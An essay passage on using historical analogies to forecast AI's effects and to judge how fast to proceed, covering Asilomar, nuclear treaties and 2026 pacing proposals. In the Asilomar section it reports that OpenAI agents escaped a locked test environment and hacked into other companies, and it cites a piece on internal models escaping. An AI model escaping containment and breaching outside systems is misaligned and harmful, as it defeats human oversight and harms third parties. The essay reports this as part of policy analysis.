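The best-known remedy for careless analogies is in *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. They advised officials to first separate what they know about a situation from what is unclear and what they only presume. They also advised that whenever someone mentions a historical parallel, officials write down how it resembles the present and how it differs before discussing what to do.

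When North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, President Truman thought of Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, a summary for military planners, notes that the differences between those cases and Korea become much more obvious when one compares the local situation, the wider threats and domestic politics. In each of the earlier cases, other countries had failed to resist an aggressor. That was a reason to defend South Korea, but not to go on and conquer the North, as American-led forces tried to do that autumn, bringing China into the war.

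A list can also show that the outcome of the source case isn't known yet. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Smartphones and the internet pose a similar problem as sources for AI, because their effects on the economy are still unfolding.

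There is little evidence that the procedure improves forecasts. Neustadt and May built their book around a few successes and a larger number of what Kirkus Reviews' *THINKING IN TIME* calls "horror stories", including President Ford's plan in 1976 to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Ford's officials had the deadly flu of 1918 in mind. Listing the differences between the two cases might have made them less certain, but they could not have learned from it whether the epidemic would come. The decisive difference is also easy to find once the outcome is known, and cases chosen because they went wrong can't show how often the same reasoning succeeds.

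In 2004, Green and Armstrong searched for earlier tests of the accuracy of forecasting by analogy and found almost none. In their own study, experts listed similarities and differences, much as Neustadt and May recommend, but they also rated the cases, and a rule then produced the final forecast. The improvement from 32 to 46 percent could have come from any of these steps.

A direct test would be fairly inexpensive, because the Census Bureau already collects data on firms' AI use. Researchers could ask two randomly chosen groups of forecasters what share of American firms will report using AI a year from now, and have only one group list similarities and differences first.

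## Can the past tell us how cautiously to proceed?

Predicting how fast AI will change the world does not settle how fast it should. Someone in 1900 who predicted that most American families would own a car within thirty years would still have had to decide whether drivers needed a test. The two questions are connected, though, because a slower transition gives people longer to notice and correct mistakes, and a decision to slow down would make some forecasts wrong.

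Anthropic's chief executive similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, even a reliable count of how often past technologies ended in disaster would be a poor guide to the risk from AI, because it would mix careful builders with careless ones.

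### "It turned out well before"

The optimistic argument is that printing, steam and electricity all frightened people but left humanity better off, so AI probably will too. The mathematician John von Neumann gave a careful version in 1955, writing mainly about nuclear weapons and climate control. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes him as saying that people have survived comparable trials before and appear to have "a congenital ability to come through", though with more or less trouble each time. But he blamed the danger on the speed of progress, and thought that safety would still take a long series of small, correct decisions.

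The argument holds only if "well" takes account of the people who lost. Someone who calls the Industrial Revolution a success usually means that it was good for people alive now, though many British workers waited decades for better wages and the handloom weavers never got them. Farming is a starker case, because studies of ancient DNA suggest that the farmers who reached Britain about 6,000 years ago almost entirely replaced the hunter-gatherers already living there, leaving hardly anyone to judge the change from the hunter-gatherers' side.

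A transition can also leave people better off while doing far more harm than necessary. Cars are useful, but in the 1920s American companies began adding lead to gasoline, and they continued after medical researchers warned in 1925 that it would poison the public. The United States did not ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996. To judge how cautious people should have been, we need to compare cars running on leaded gasoline with cars running on unleaded, rather than with a world without cars.

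### Who would be here to judge?

If an earlier transition had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Suppose humanity faces ten great transitions, each with a 10 percent chance of ending it. Its chance of surviving all ten is 35 percent, but would be 99 percent if each transition carried a risk of only 0.1 percent. In both cases, survivors would see ten successes out of ten.

Philosophers disagree about what the survivors can infer. Survival was 2.8 times as likely if the risks were low as if they were high. On one view, the record therefore favors low risks by that factor. On another, it favors neither level, because nobody could have observed a different record. Even on the first view, someone who began by thinking the two levels equally likely would give the higher one a 26 percent chance.

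This problem applies fully only to disasters that leave no survivors. If electricity had ruined the countries that adopted it, historians would have recorded it. The historical record is therefore decent evidence that new technologies seldom ruin the societies that use them, but weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

Near misses are more informative because people survive to count them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain wrongly believed that war had begun and considered firing a nuclear torpedo, until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. If we count nuclear weapons among the technologies humanity has survived, we should also consider how close it came to not surviving them. Extraterrestrial civilizations could in principle provide the missing examples of failure. Nielsen quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1978 considered whether we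 see no sign of such civilizations because they all destroy themselves. Sagan thought it was too early to despair, and we still have no known cases.

### People did steer

The fish that moved onto land had no foresight and could not steer that transition, but lawmakers helped steer industrialization. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the rule. After boiler explosions killed hundreds of people on American steamboats, Congress passed a law in 1852 that required pressure tests for boilers and licenses for engineers. These laws are evidence against some optimists' argument that nobody needs to steer the adoption of AI because nobody steered the earlier transitions.

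The good results of industrialization thus came partly from steering, and we can't tell how things would have gone without it. The steering often came late. The Factory Act of 1833 passed 62 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill.

### Printing, fire and an alien starship

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a different lesson from history in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In an essay that The Free Press reprinted, *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), he argues that nobody could have foreseen the effects of printing or fire, but that it was still right to go ahead with both. He accepts that printing did terrible harm, including by contributing to Europe's wars of religion, but writes that anyone replaying history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat".

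Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" because nobody can foresee AI's effects. He considers every specific scenario unlikely, including human extinction. He suspects that people who reason about AI at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future that turns out well. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment (methods for getting AI to do what people intend) and has funded some of it.

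Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. If astronomers saw a starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring. Alexander considers three ways in which Cowen might get from ignorance to safety:

- **Base rates.** Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.
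- **Counting scenarios.** If AI could turn out in a hundred ways and extinction is only one of them, its chance might seem to be 1 percent. But then anyone could lower the risk by thinking of more scenarios.
- **Lack of proof.** Early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and it did.

Alexander's count of human species is shaky, since some lived at the same time and interbred, and none built its successor. But he needs only to show that a rival reference class exists, and he doesn't base his own estimate of a 33 percent chance of extinction on the count. His advice to give a statement a 50 percent probability when we know nothing about it is less defensible. By that rule, the probabilities that the aliens have come mainly to trade, mainly to preach and mainly to study us would each be 50 percent,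 which adds up to 150 percent. Ignorance does not show that AI is safe, but we can't derive a probability of danger from it either.

Cowen's examples also weaken his conclusion. If nobody in 1450 could foresee what printing would do, its good effects could not have been a reason to go ahead at the time. People can also sometimes predict a failure even when they can't predict a technology's place in history. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* gives the example of engineers who can tell that a certain reactor design might melt down.

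Cowen's argument that standing still is not an option is a stronger part of his essay, and Alexander mostly leaves it alone. Cowen thinks the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, and that American dominance may be too, so refusing AI would also have unpredictable consequences. That is a good reason to weigh the risks of refusing AI as well as those of building it, but someone could accept the whole argument and still prefer to build AI at half the speed.

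### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse explore the effects of speed by imagining that everything invented and discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. In this scenario, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote of the real crisis that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

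If technology advanced ten times faster and people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same history would take a tenth of the time. Problems arise when technology speeds up but people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Faster technological change would be hardest on institutions that learn by trial and error, because they change only after something has gone wrong. The United States banned leaded gasoline 71 years after the first public warnings about it. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, about seven centuries' worth of new technology would arrive during a delay that long.

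MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to cause an acceleration like this. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that AI systems need about a tenth as much of it each year to do the same work. Together, these trends mean companies could run 25 times as many AI researchers each year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse say slow experiments would still hold back some fields, such as drug development.

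If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations will take decades to adapt to AI, hospitals and courts will have decades to correct their mistakes. But slow adoption doesn't protect against a capability that is dangerous before many people use it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Replacing such standards is slow. The US standards agency took from 2016 to 2024 to choose its first standards for resisting quantum computers.

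### What delay costs

Delay also harms people. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if AI were going to cure it completely, each week's delay would result in about 190,000 more deaths.

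The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 43,000 would save 190,000 lives on average, as many as a week's delay would lose. The delay would therefore save lives overall if it allowed enough safety work to cut the risk by more than that, even without counting future generations, but it would only lose lives if nobody learned anything useful. This comparison is crude, because clinical trials may limit cures more than AI does.

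Opponents of delay also point out that rivals may continue. Cowen asked in 2023 why America should wait and get "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem", and saw no prospect of international cooperation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies train on the output of American models and may steal the models. This would only reduce the problem, since China could still do its own research.

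Rules can also protect established firms. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The law suited railway and stagecoach companies, and Parliament kept strict limits on road vehicles until 1896. Tooze warned that a sudden halt to AI could also hurt the wider economy, because so much investment now depends on it.

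### Asilomar and other precedents for restraint

The best-known case of scientists holding back their own work involves recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment that could have put genes from a tumor-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists objected, and he postponed it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and laboratories appear to have complied.

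About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. These precautions included more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The group ruled out a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar guidelines a condition of its funding. It began to relax them a few years later as the feared harms failed to appear. By 1978 scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin.

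Asilomar shows that researchers can pause before anything has gone wrong and still get the benefits soon afterward. But the absence of accidents doesn't prove that the pause and precautions prevented a disaster, since the danger may have been small all along. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, later thought it was a mistake.

Several things that helped at Asilomar are missing for AI. The biologists stopped a short list of experiments for seven months, while AI companies would have to slow their main business. Many of the laboratories depended on public grants, which gave the NIH power over researchers who disagreed. Containment was also easier to design for the biologists' experiments than it is for AI. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's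 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Treaties between rival countries are a closer match for the problem of competition. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and underwater, where other countries had a good chance of detecting a test. They left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons program for years after joining it.

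These two treaties suggest that rivals can jointly restrain themselves when each can check on the others. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* likewise treats verification as a condition for any collective slowdown in AI. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but the appeal came without verification, and no leading company paused.

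### The pacing proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had at least 1,386 signatures. They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees wanted these tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

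One of the signatories argued for care using a comparison that optimists favor. The signatory commented that if AI will transform the world as much as electricity did, "we better be intentional about how it is introduced to the world".

In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also make companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

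Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

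Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed about how much difference this makes. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reports that in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the delay holds up one training run while the company's other research continues.

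The two men are measuring different things. A company that delays by six weeks can lose much of its lead over a competitor and barely change the date at which dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time. If the company makes its model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if the date doesn't change.

The waiting periods have larger effects in the group's model because companies would have to wait again with each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

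| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These figures are uncertain and come from a model built by people who expect AI to speed up its own development. They still suggest the waiting period would fall short of Amodei's aim. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock explain that while a company waits, its researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

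Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and believes careful companies can make the risks very small. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely. We can't estimate that time from past transitions, because nobody in them had to solve the same problem.

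David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects to Amodei's plan for another reason. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. In a statement quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he says large labs can absorb the fixed costs of complying, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A yearly bill of $5 million would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and half of revenue for one with $10 million.

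That objection is strong against rules that apply to everyone, but weaker against rules that apply only to companies training the most powerful models. Exempting smaller models also carries a risk, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. The fact that Anthropic might gain from the rules doesn't settle whether they are good. The red flag law would have been just as bad if no railway company had liked it, because it imposed a heavy burden and did little for safety.

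*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the labs to slow down voluntarily and said that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline them. Amodei answers that safety requires both liability and regulation, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Liability is a form of trial and error. It works well for common harms that a company can afford to pay for, but a court can't award damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue.

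In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals in Congress for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. The regulator would have power over companies that refused to slow down, as the NIH had over biologists who wanted its grants, but the regulator's power would apply only within the United States.
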